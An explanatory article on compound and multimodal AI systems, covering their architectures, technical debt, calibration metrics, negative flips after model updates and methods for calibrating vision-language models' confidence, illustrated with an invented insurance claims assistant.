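# AI systems built from several models and modalities: transparency, calibration and repeated fine-tuning

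## What these systems are and how they are put together

Many products sold as "an AI" contain several models and a good deal of ordinary software. A telephone assistant, for instance, may use one model to turn speech into text, a search tool to fetch the customer's records, a language model to compose the reply and a fixed rule to block replies on certain subjects. This is a compound system, which does its task through several interacting components, at least one of them a learned model. A component can be a model, a retriever (a search tool that passes relevant documents to a model), a rule set, a solver or another tool. A compound system is also a hybrid system if some of its components are learned models and others follow explicit rules.

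Building a product from several components makes it harder to evaluate. Each component may come with its own test results, but the customer receives only the combined output. Anyone who plans to rely on that output for months or years needs to know whether its stated confidence is reliable, where a wrong answer came from, and what the last update changed.

### Inside a multimodal model

What users think of as one model can itself be made of several parts joined together. A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, most often images and text. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the typical design as an image encoder, a connecting layer (also called a projector or adapter) and a large language model.

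To answer a question about a picture, the encoder first divides the picture into small squares, or patches, and produces a vector for each one, a list of numbers that represents what the patch shows. The connecting layer converts each vector into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches and the words of the question as one sequence and generates the answer piece by piece. In the notation of Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*,

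$$V = E(x), \qquad Z = P(V), \qquad p(a \mid x, q) = f(a \mid [Z; \mathrm{emb}(q)])$$

Here $x$ is the image, $q$ the question and $a$ the answer. $E$ is the encoder, $P$ the connecting layer and $f$ the language model. The question's word vectors are $\mathrm{emb}(q)$, and the semicolon means that one sequence is placed after the other.

Lee and colleagues built a model that handles images and text by combining parts of two existing models. They connected an image encoder with about 400 million parameters (the numbers that training sets), taken from Kimi K2.6, to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters. They left both parts unchanged and trained only a connecting layer of 50 million parameters. On MMMU-Pro, a test of exam-style questions that come with images, the model got 56.8% right. It still got 42.3% right with the images removed, compared with 12.2% for random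 guessing, so a right answer is weak evidence that the image contributed to it. On one task, comparing how much light two surfaces reflect, adding the image lowered accuracy by 14.1 percentage points.

Multimodal designs differ in how early they combine different kinds of data. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three cases. In late fusion, developers train an encoder and a language model separately and then join them. In mid-fusion, separate encoders feed features into the intermediate layers of a network built for several kinds of data. Early fusion uses no independent encoders and maps all data into one shared space from the start. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) calls late fusion a prevailing method but reports a growing shift towards early fusion.

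Published models differ in data, size and computing budget, so it was hard to tell from them whether a separate vision encoder improves a model. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, trained every variant from scratch on the same data with the same total computation. An encoder trained jointly with the language model did as well as one pretrained separately. Models with no encoder did worse on questions about images, especially those that required reading text and charts, even when an equal number of parameters was added elsewhere. Most current models still use a pretrained encoder, but if developers switch to joint training, fewer multimodal models will contain a part that was first trained separately.

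### From one model to a system

The boundary between a complicated model and a compound system is not obvious. In *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, Schiestle and Imbrie (2025) distinguish them by training. The parts of a single model learn together in one training process, while a compound system handles data in ways that no such process learned. For example, a car that detects objects with cameras, radar and laser sensors uses a compound system if each sensor has its own network and the predictions are combined afterwards, but a single model if one network is trained on all the signals. The GLM-5.2 model with its added encoder is hard to classify this way because its three parts have different training histories. It still makes sense to call it one model, because the parts exchange only vectors and produce a single answer.

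The term "compound AI system" comes from *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, an essay on the blog of Berkeley's AI research lab. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) argued there that developers increasingly got their best results by building systems around models. In their hypothetical example, a model solves 30% of programming-contest problems. Tripling its training budget would raise that to 35%, while sampling many answers from the existing model and testing each might raise it to 80%. They also pointed out that a system can fetch fresh information, filter a model's output and match its spending to the value of the task.

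The simplest arrangement is the pipeline, in which components run in a fixed order and upstream components supply the input of downstream ones. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline in its study of deployed agents, which are systems in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks of several steps. The agent prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment. It looks up what the insurance covers, reviews the medical need and then identifies risks, always in that order.

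A router estimates from the input how hard or specialised a request is and sends it to one of several models, which saves money when the estimate is right and loses accuracy when it is wrong. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) distinguishes routers from cascades, which always start with the cheapest model and move to a more expensive one only if a scoring function rates the first answer as insufficient. In the paper's test on 100 school mathematics problems, a small model already solved 78%. The saving depends on identifying the other 22%, so a cascade needs a reliable measure of confidence to work, even if its users don't ask for one.

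In a generator-checker system, one component proposes candidate outputs and another accepts, rejects or ranks them. Google's AlphaCode 2 generated up to a million candidate programs for a problem, then filtered and scored them. The checker may be a second model or something much simpler, such as a script that runs each program on test inputs.

Voting combines several answers to the same question, either from different models or from repeated runs of one. Zaharia and colleagues cite Google's Gemini, which scored 90.0% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, when the system generated 32 answers with reasoning for each question and chose the most common one if enough agreed. It scored 83.7% with a simpler method that put five worked examples in the prompt. Voting helps to the extent that the models or runs fail on different questions. Components that tend to fail on the same inputs have correlated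 errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems.

Hybrid systems join a learned model to a rule engine or a solver. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, a language model suggests auxiliary constructions for a geometry problem, and a symbolic engine deduces what follows from them. This design is attractive because anyone can read the rules, and the same input always gives the same deduction. A rule engine can also act as a guardrail at the end of a system, blocking outputs that break a policy, whichever model produced them.

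Last, a closed loop, or feedback loop, sends a system's outputs back as later inputs or training data. The loop can run through people and databases for months before its effects show.

Practical systems mix these arrangements, and two requests to the same system may pass through different components. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, model a system as a graph whose points are operations and whose arrows are possible transfers of output. The current input and the intermediate results determine which arrows are active. Gravara and colleagues compared compound systems with single large models on object detection, question answering and mathematics. The compound systems were 2.5 to 4 points less accurate, but they cut delay by up to 60% and cost by up to 71%. On that evidence, speed and cost are better reasons to build a compound system than accuracy, though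 AlphaCode 2 and Gemini show accuracy gains.

No firm figures show how common these systems are. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025. Half of the interviewed teams combined models. In the survey, 59% of deployed agents coordinated several models and 41% used one, but these percentages cover only 22 systems, and the researchers warn against treating their figures as fixed rates. Counting only agents with several models also understates how common compound systems are, since an agent with one model and a search tool is already a compound system.

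### An invented example: the claims assistant

The following system and all its figures are invented. An insurer uses a claims assistant for damage to cars and houses. It works in five steps.

1. The photo model, a multimodal model from one supplier, turns the customer's photographs into a written description of the damage.
2. The cost model, a language model from a second supplier, estimates the repair cost from that description and the policy text. It adds a range and a confidence to the estimate.
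3. The rule engine, written by the insurer's own staff, enforces limits. It subtracts the customer's excess and caps the payment at the policy's maximum.
4. The checking model compares the estimate with the description and the policy text, and either passes it or refers the claim to a human claims handler.
5. When the claim closes, its photographs, description and final payment join the data on which the insurer later fine-tunes (trains further) the first two models.

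This is a pipeline with a rule engine, a checker and a closed loop. The cost model never receives the photographs. If the photo model's description mentions a dented bonnet but omits a cracked headlamp, no later component has the information needed to detect the omission.

### Where the concern came from

Concern about such chains predates today's language models. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google applied to machine learning the metaphor of technical debt, the extra work that building something quickly creates later. They argued that learned models erode the boundaries that let software engineers change one module without changing the rest. They called the basic problem entanglement and summarized it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes its inputs, so a change in one can alter the weight of all the others.

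Sculley and colleagues describe two other problems that could easily arise in the claims assistant. Suppose the cost model's estimates are too low for electric cars. The quick remedy is to add a small model that takes the estimate and learns a correction. If someone adds another correction the next year for older electric cars, the result is a correction cascade, and eventually even improving the original cost model can make the final figures worse. Suppose also that the insurer's fraud department has begun reading the estimates from a log file and feeding them into its own model. The department is an undeclared consumer, a user of the output whom the maintainers do not know about and will not warn before a change. Sculley and colleagues recommended access restrictions to prevent this, since engineers under deadline pressure will use whatever signal is most readily available. The paper draws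 on experience at Google and does not measure how often these problems occur.

In their 2024 Berkeley essay, Zaharia and colleagues extended the concern to systems built on language models. They noted that a spam filter's success rate is easy to track, but an agent that does the same job may use a varying number of steps and outside services for each message. In *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) took 31 kinds of debt known from earlier machine-learning systems and worked out what each becomes in systems of interacting agents. Their list includes corrupted shared memory, fragile coordination and failures that spread from one agent to the next. They derived the mapping by argument, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

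### Scoring stated confidence

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the example of a model that assigns a confidence of 0.7 to ten answers and gets seven right, which makes it perfectly calibrated on those ten. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong and can't be right 70% of the time.

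Lane counts 82 major metrics. The usual one is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions, weighted by group size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b \rvert$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ the number of all answers, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ the group's accuracy and average confidence. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains the weighting as compensation for groups of unequal size. Take 200 answers from the cost model, where "right" means within 10% of the final cost:

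| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap (points) | Weight | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 15 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 7.5 percentage points. All of it comes from the higher-confidence answers, which a busy claims handler is least likely to review.

A low ECE can hide calibration errors. Suppose the 60% group contains 50 claims about cars, 40 of them right, and 50 claims about roofs, 20 of them right. The group scores as perfectly calibrated, although the model is underconfident about cars and badly overconfident about roofs. Grouping answers by confidence can also hide errors, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. If answers at 55% confidence are right 65% of the time and an equal number at 65% confidence are right 55% of the time, a group that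 contains both shows no gap between confidence and accuracy.

Calibration is also a different thing from accuracy, and *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* (2025) stresses that neither allows one to infer the other. A cost model that attached 67.5% to all 200 answers in the table would have an ECE of zero, because 135 of them are right. It would also be of no use for deciding which claims need a second look. The Brier score penalises this. *GRACE* (2025), a benchmark for calibration, defines it as the mean squared difference between the stated confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

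$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

The answers in the table have a Brier score of 0.225, where lower is better. Lowering the overconfident 90% to 75% brings the score to 0.214, while using the uniform 67.5% gives 0.219. Both changes give an ECE of zero, but the first has the better Brier score because it still separates safer answers from riskier ones.

For estimates given as a range, the corresponding measure is coverage, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the stated interval or set. If the cost model's ranges are meant to contain the final cost 90% of the time but do so for only 164 of 200 closed claims, coverage is 82% and the ranges are too narrow. Coverage means little without the width of the ranges, because a range from zero to a million euros would contain nearly every final cost.

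### What an average hides when a version changes

Components change after they are tested. Suppliers release new versions, and owners repeatedly train their models further on new data or tasks, which is called continual fine-tuning. For example, the insurer might fine-tune the cost model on roof claims and compare the old and new versions on the same ten cases.

| Version | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Car 4 | Car 5 | Roof 1 | Roof 2 | Roof 3 | Roof 4 | Roof 5 | Right |
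|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 7 |
| New | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 7 |

Average accuracy is 70% both times, but six of the ten outcomes differ. The model now gets three cars right instead of five. This is forgetting, a loss of performance on earlier tasks after training on new ones. Car 4, Car 5 and Roof 1 are negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Forgetting and negative flips need separate names because the model can get worse on a single case, such as Roof 1, while improving on roofs as a whole. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) calls the opposite change, from wrong to right, a positive flip.

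Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's right answers that the new one loses. Here it is three in seven, or 43%. Counted against all ten cases it would be 30%, so reports of the rate should state the denominator. They compared successive releases within four families of open models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points across five updates, but in each update the new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 programming tasks that the old version had solved. After one upgrade, the answer to a question about the loudest animal on Earth changed from the blue whale to the howler monkey. These were small models released between 2023 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for the large models of late 2026, but a model of any size can improve on average while failing cases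 that its predecessor got right.

### Three senses of transparency

People who ask for a "transparent" AI system may want any of three things, and a system can supply one without the others.

Researchers who study the internals of models usually use "transparency" to mean relating a model's internal numbers to concepts. Lee and colleagues investigated which part of GLM-5.2, an assembled model, recognises a dog on grass. They used the logit lens, an established method that compares the internal state at each layer with the model's output vocabulary. "Dog" emerged only in the middle layers, which suggested that the language model did the recognising. The Jacobian lens, which also accounts for how the remaining layers will change that state, showed "dog" from layer 12 of 78. A separate test on the connecting layer's output supported the view that the concept arrives from the image side. The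 results therefore depended on the method, and the logit lens pointed to the wrong part.

To settle a complaint, an operator more often needs to see what passed between components. For the claims assistant, that means the damage description, the policy clauses the cost model received, the estimate, the rule that changed it and the checking model's verdict. Zaharia and colleagues advise developers to track every step and intermediate output of a compound system, and commercial tools exist for this. Operators can keep such a log even with closed models, whose internals they cannot inspect. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 relied on closed models.

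Auditors and courts will ask who supplied and changed what. Answering them requires a record of each component's supplier and version, every edit to a prompt or rule, and where each piece of training data came from and what it was derived from. One team in the same interviews had to run old models alongside new ones because upgrades broke its workflows, so the date of a case would not be enough to show which model had handled it. The claims assistant could fail to meet this requirement even if it logged every description. If the photo model's supplier replaced the model overnight without notice, the log would not show that a different model wrote the descriptions from then on.

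## Confidence in a model that reads both images and text

Suppose the insurer asks the photo model whether a photograph shows a broken headlamp, and the model answers yes with 60% confidence. The confidence could be low because the photograph is dark, in which case the customer should send a better one. It could also be low because the model is unsure whether a hairline mark on a clearly visible lamp counts as a break, and then a new photograph would not help. Even when confidence is high, the model may have answered yes without using the photograph, because people mostly ask about headlamps that are broken.

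Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, reviewed 1,000 answers from a model they had trained to state its confidence. Most wrong answers with a confidence above 40% came from visual details that the model had misread or invented. Others came from faulty reasoning, and the rest from assumptions that the model followed instead of the image.

### Answers that ignore the image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) took questions about images and removed the images, in 20 categories from medicine to everyday scenes. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, still described visual details, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompts included extra instructions that evaluators commonly add, most models did so 90–100% of the time. If a photograph fails to upload, a model can therefore still produce a normal-looking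 description of damage.

The researchers also ran four leading models on six standard benchmarks without the images, and the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. The proportion kept depends heavily on the questions. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models including Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 57–94% with the image and 49–60% without it. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models scored 40–69% on the benchmark's basic questions with the image and only 5–9% without it.

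Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the training objective. Standard training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the right answer $A$, given a question $Q$ and an image $V$. They compared the lowest loss (training error) that any model can reach with the lowest loss available to a model that ignores images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text only}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

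The right-hand side is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the answers can mostly be guessed from the questions, it is close to zero, and training barely penalises a model for ignoring the image. Ordinary training data also contains no blank or mismatched images, so the model never learns how to respond to them.

Ahmed and colleagues' remedy was to pair each training question with its own image, a blank image and two wrong images, and to train the model to decline to answer in the last three cases. Across 15 training runs on 10 models, the share of unsupported answers to blank or wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. However, the models sometimes declined when the image was valid. In four runs of one model, this happened on 3.5–25% of valid images, and whether the remedy is usable could depend on where in that range a run falls.

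### Where a confidence number comes from

The most direct source is the model's own token probabilities. A token is a word or piece of a word, and the model computes a score for every token it might produce next. For a multiple-choice question with scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for the option labels, the confidence in option $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

This number combines the influence of the image and the text, so it does not show whether the image mattered. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a version of it averaged over the whole response in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*. When they added more and more noise to the part of the image that held the key evidence, accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed almost flat.

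Stated confidence is easier to get because it requires only prompting the model for a number, but that number need not match anything the model has computed. In text-only models, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated internal signal of accuracy that was almost unrelated to the signal behind the stated number.

Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, compared token probabilities and stated confidence in seven models on six image benchmarks. One of their measures was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance level. On one benchmark, ConBench, the token probabilities of Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 86%, but its stated confidence reached only 36%, so the model tended to state higher confidence when it was wrong. Dang and colleagues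 then fitted a small model that combines the two confidence scores and the agreement between them. For GPT-4o on the MMStar benchmark, this lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 21.7 points, the lower of the two original figures, to 7.7. It did not improve the ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

A third approach is to sample several answers and count how many agree. This can reveal that the model is guessing if its guesses differ. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to make a diagnosis from a medical image it had not been given, its diagnoses varied. But if language habits always lead the model to the same answer, the samples agree whether or not it used the image. They also agree if the model misreads the image the same way each time. Every extra sample requires another run of the model.

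### VL-Calibration step by step

Xiao and colleagues' method, VL-Calibration, trains a model to give one confidence for what it sees and another for how it reasons. The model first describes the image, then reasons towards an answer, and gives each part a score from 0 to 10. Scaled to lie between 0 and 1, these are the visual confidence $c_{vis}$ and the reasoning confidence $c_{reas}$. The method combines them with the harmonic mean:

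$$\Phi = \frac{2\, c_{vis}\, c_{reas}}{c_{vis} + c_{reas}}$$

A visual confidence of 0.2 and a reasoning confidence of 1.0 give a combined score of 0.33, while the ordinary average would be 0.6. The lower score pulls the result down more than it would in an ordinary average, which makes sense because flawless reasoning from a misread picture is still likely to give a wrong answer.

Training the visual score requires a target, and nobody has labelled thousands of image descriptions as right or wrong. Xiao and colleagues therefore estimate visual certainty from the model itself. They hide a random 80% of the image and measure how far the model's predictions for each token of its description move:

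$$D_{KL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid z_{<t}, I)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid z_{<t}, I')\big)$$

Here $I$ is the full image, $I'$ the masked one, $T$ the number of tokens in the description, and $\pi(\cdot \mid z_{<t}, I)$ the model's probabilities for the next token given the text so far and the full image. The KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another: $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$. Suppose the model gives "cracked" 90% and "intact" 10% with the full photograph, but 50% each with the masked one. The divergence is then 0.37. If masking changes nothing, the divergence is zero, and the word probably came from learned word patterns rather than the image.

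A model can depend on the image and still be torn between two readings of it. The method therefore also computes the average entropy of the description, which is low when one token clearly dominates at each position:

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid z_{<t}, I)\log \pi(v \mid z_{<t}, I)$$

The visual certainty score is high when the divergence is large and the entropy small, with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to avoid taking the logarithm of zero:

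$$S_{vis} = \log(D_{KL} + \epsilon) - \log(H + \epsilon)$$

The method then standardises these scores within each training batch and maps them to values $\tilde{S}$ between 0 and 1.

The last step is reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely. The model answers each of 12,000 training questions eight times, and training favours the answers that earn more than the average of their group. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

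$$R = y - 2\,(\Phi - y)^2 - 0.4\,(c_{vis} - \tilde{S})^2$$

The first term rewards a correct answer. The second is the Brier penalty on the combined confidence, and the third pulls the visual confidence towards the estimated certainty. In answers that do worse than their group, the method also increases the penalty by up to 10% on description tokens with low visual certainty.

Xiao and colleagues tested the method on thirteen benchmarks. The figures below show accuracy (in percent) and ECE (in percentage points) before and after training for the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL.

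| Benchmark | 4B accuracy | 4B ECE | 8B accuracy | 8B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaMath | 48.6 → 75.3 | 42.3 → 8.1 | 68.0 → 78.4 | 46.0 → 5.8 |
| Geo3K | 51.4 → 67.1 | 77.3 → 7.3 | 51.4 → 72.9 | 73.4 → 5.6 |
| MathVerse | 42.6 → 80.7 | 56.1 → 4.2 | 62.2 → 83.8 | 37.2 → 5.5 |
| MathVerse, vision-dependent part | 28.3 → 78.1 | 50.8 → 5.6 | 57.3 → 80.4 | 39.8 → 5.2 |
| MathVision | 17.1 → 48.3 | 79.4 → 17.0 | 26.6 → 54.0 | 42.8 → 9.4 |
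| MathVista | 67.9 → 73.0 | 25.4 → 10.7 | 67.8 → 77.1 | 45.9 → 7.9 |
| WeMath | 58.0 → 82.0 | 26.8 → 4.8 | 69.9 → 83.6 | 38.8 → 3.9 |
| LogicVista | 45.6 → 57.0 | 31.5 → 20.3 | 50.8 → 61.1 | 30.8 → 10.9 |
| CLEVR | 92.0 → 93.5 | 2.5 → 3.5 | 91.0 → 94.0 | 33.2 → 2.9 |
| A-OKVQA | 83.6 → 87.5 | 2.2 → 1.7 | 82.9 → 87.5 | 5.7 → 5.9 |
| MMK12 | 48.9 → 74.7 | 43.2 → 8.3 | 58.5 → 80.9 | 30.1 → 3.9 |
| MMMU-Pro | 24.9 → 45.8 | 47.4 → 33.5 | 38.3 → 52.2 | 51.8 → 22.0 |
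| ViRL-39K | 62.0 → 81.6 | 62.2 → 2.6 | 68.9 → 83.5 | 46.0 → 3.3 |
| Average | 51.6 → 72.7 | 42.1 → 9.8 | 61.0 → 76.1 | 40.1 → 7.1 |

The paper's text gives 20.4 points as the 8B model's starting ECE, but its benchmark figures average 40.1.

Most of this improvement can be achieved with a single confidence, without separating the two. An earlier method, RLCR, uses reinforcement learning with a Brier penalty on a single confidence, and it brought the 4B model to 70.4% accuracy and an ECE of 16.7 points. That is almost four fifths of the total fall in ECE. Splitting the confidence without giving the visual part its own target lowered ECE only slightly further, to 16.4 points. The visual certainty target lowered it to 12.1 points, and the heavier token penalties to 9.8.

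The visual score helps most clearly when the image is missing. On DynaMath questions, the original 4B model's average stated confidence was 93% with the images and 70% without them. RLCR lowered the average without images to 53%, and VL-Calibration lowered it to 22%.

The visual score is an imperfect measure of whether a model has described an image correctly. Xiao and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro judge 1,500 image descriptions, and the certainty score ranked a correct description above an incorrect one about 75% of the time. A model that attends closely to a photograph but confidently misreads it would get a high score. The standardisation also makes $\tilde{S}$ relative to the other answers in the batch, so it does not measure the share of descriptions that are correct. The ECE figures apply to the combined confidence, so the insurer cannot read a visual confidence of 80% as an 80% chance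 that the description is right. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, and the largest model tested had 30 billion parameters.

### Comparing the real image with a black one

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, leave the model unchanged and train a small separate network, called a probe, to estimate the model's confidence. They run each training question through the model twice, once with its image and once with a black image of the same size. Each time they record the hidden state, the list of numbers in the model's last layer just before it starts to answer. The probe uses a hidden state to estimate the probability that the answer will be right.

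Part of the training is ordinary: the probe learns from labels that mark each answer as right or wrong. The new part is a ranking penalty, which applies only to questions that the model answered correctly:

$$\ell_{rank} = \max\big(0,\; \gamma - (\hat p_{\text{real}} - \hat p_{\text{black}})\big)$$

The probe avoids the penalty only if its confidence with the real image exceeds its confidence with the black one by at least $\gamma$. After training, the probe needs only the run with the real image, because the comparison has already shaped its parameters.

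The researchers trained probes for five open models with up to 27 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from GQA, a general set of questions about images. They tested them on 30,514 questions from seven datasets, including medical images and financial charts. The averages over the five models were:

| Source of confidence | ECE (points) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of "true" when asked whether the answer is true | 38.0 | 55.7 |
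| Stated confidence | 27.5 | 65.6 |
| Probe without the black-image comparison | 9.3 | 76.6 |
| Probe with the black-image comparison | 7.1 | 78.6 |

Most of the gain comes from reading the model's internal state instead of asking the model about itself. As with VL-Calibration, the part that concerns the image adds a modest further improvement. On two of the five models, another probing method had a lower ECE than the comparison did.

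Suppliers of closed models do not expose hidden states, so the insurer could not train such a probe for a photo model available only through an API. The insurer could instead run the same request with and without the photograph and compare the two descriptions. Asadi and colleagues point out that a model whose answers barely change without the image is not basing them on the image. Running each request twice roughly doubles the cost, and the comparison would not catch a model that uses the photograph but misreads it.

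### When a multimodal model gets only text

Many requests to multimodal models contain no image, and on these a multimodal model can be less accurate and worse calibrated than the language model it was built from. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with Vicuna-1.5-7B, the text-only model that LLaVA's developers started from. On text-only exam questions from MMLU and ARC, Vicuna got 53.9% right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 20.1 points, while LLaVA got 39.8% right with an ECE of 42.0 points.

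These are old models, and the gap was much smaller in a newer pair. Qwen2.5-7B scored 83.4% with an ECE of 3.4 points, and its multimodal relative Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct scored 81.0% with an ECE of 7.8 points. That difference may not come entirely from the images, because the multimodal version was also trained to follow instructions, which *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* describes as a cause of overconfidence.

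Kim and colleagues ran another experiment that resembles the step in the claims assistant where the cost model receives a description of the damage instead of the photograph. They gave LLaVA 4,500 questions about images, then replaced each image with a detailed description, and finally with a new image generated from that description.

| Input besides the question | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
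| Original image | 88.3 | 8.8 |
| Description | 72.3 | 25.4 |
| New image drawn from the description | 84.4 | 14.9 |

Accuracy and calibration largely recovered with the new image, even though it cannot restore details that the description left out. Lost information therefore explains only part of the decline. The rest seems to come from using LLaVA without the kind of input it was trained on.

Kim and colleagues then trained a small module that uses only the text to generate a stand-in for the missing image vectors. It cut LLaVA's ECE on the exam questions from 42.0 to 3.7 points and raised accuracy to 62.2%. On eight other text tasks, the average ECE fell from 38.4 to 12.5 points. But they had trained the module on 2,000 multiple-choice questions of the same kind as the exam questions. On science questions that normally come with pictures, LLaVA scored 56.8% with the module and no pictures,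 compared with 54.5% with the real pictures. A stand-in made from the question can hardly contain more information about a picture than the picture itself, so the module had probably also learned how to answer multiple-choice questions.

### Temperature scaling and poor photographs

A much simpler correction also removes most of LLaVA's text-only calibration error. Temperature scaling divides all the model's option scores by one number, the temperature $T$, before turning them into probabilities:

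$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. If two options have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the odds are 9 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, giving 3 to 1, or 75% and 25%. Accuracy stays the same because the order of the options doesn't change. To choose the temperature, an operator collects questions with known answers and picks the value that gives the right answers the highest overall probability. Kim and colleagues did this with 500 questions and reduced LLaVA's ECE from 42.0 to 9.5 points.

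The formula contains no measure of image quality. Suppose the insurer fits $T$ on clear photographs, then receives hundreds of claims with dark, blurred ones after a storm. If the option scores get closer together as the photographs get worse, the scaled confidence falls too. If the scores hardly change while accuracy drops, as Du and colleagues observed, a corrected confidence of 75% stays near 75% even though fewer answers are right. No single temperature can fix this, because one that suits the blurred photographs would make the model underconfident on the clear ones.

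Accuracy can fall substantially before an image becomes useless. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), a LLaVA model answered 94% of 300 yes-or-no questions correctly with intact images, 88% with half of each image blacked out and 78% with three quarters blacked out. In nearly all the additional errors, the model answered "no" when the correct answer was "yes". A claims system that made this kind of error would overlook damage.

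Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, measured calibration at several levels of image damage. They used six benchmarks and three open models they had trained by rewarding only correct answers. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, then ECE in points.

| Model | Clean | Mild damage | Severe damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 43.7 / 35.4 | 44.1 / 35.9 | 43.6 / 36.4 |
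| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 52.7 / 31.9 | 51.6 / 32.8 | 50.0 / 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.0 / 32.3 | 63.1 / 32.6 | 61.8 / 34.0 |

In these figures, severe image corruption adds at most 2.3 points to an ECE that is already above 30, although the paper describes miscalibration as especially severe with corrupted images. Accuracy also barely falls, perhaps because the models could answer many of the questions from the text. Du and colleagues added noise to the part of the image that contained the answer, so their experiment is a better guide to a photograph in which the damaged headlamp itself is blurred.

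Cui and colleagues argue that a model's confidence will track image quality only if the model is trained to do this. Their method pairs each clean image with a damaged copy and penalises the model unless its stated confidence is lower for the copy, by a margin that grows with the severity of the damage. A second penalty applies when the model gives a wrong answer to a question as much confidence as a right one. Together, the penalties reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on severely damaged images to between 29.4 and 32.0 points and raised accuracy in all three models. An average error of 30 points is still far too large for an insurer to use the model's stated confidence to decide which claims need a human check.

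### Are multimodal models systematically overconfident?

The evidence that models reading both images and text are overconfident comes mostly from open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, tested on multiple-choice or mathematical questions. Research papers often state overconfidence as a general fact, but even in these tests the result depends on the task. Before any calibration training, Qwen3-VL-4B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 79.4 points on MathVision, a set of competition problems of which it solved 17%. On A-OKVQA, which asks common-sense questions about scenes, it got 84% right and its ECE was 2.2 points.

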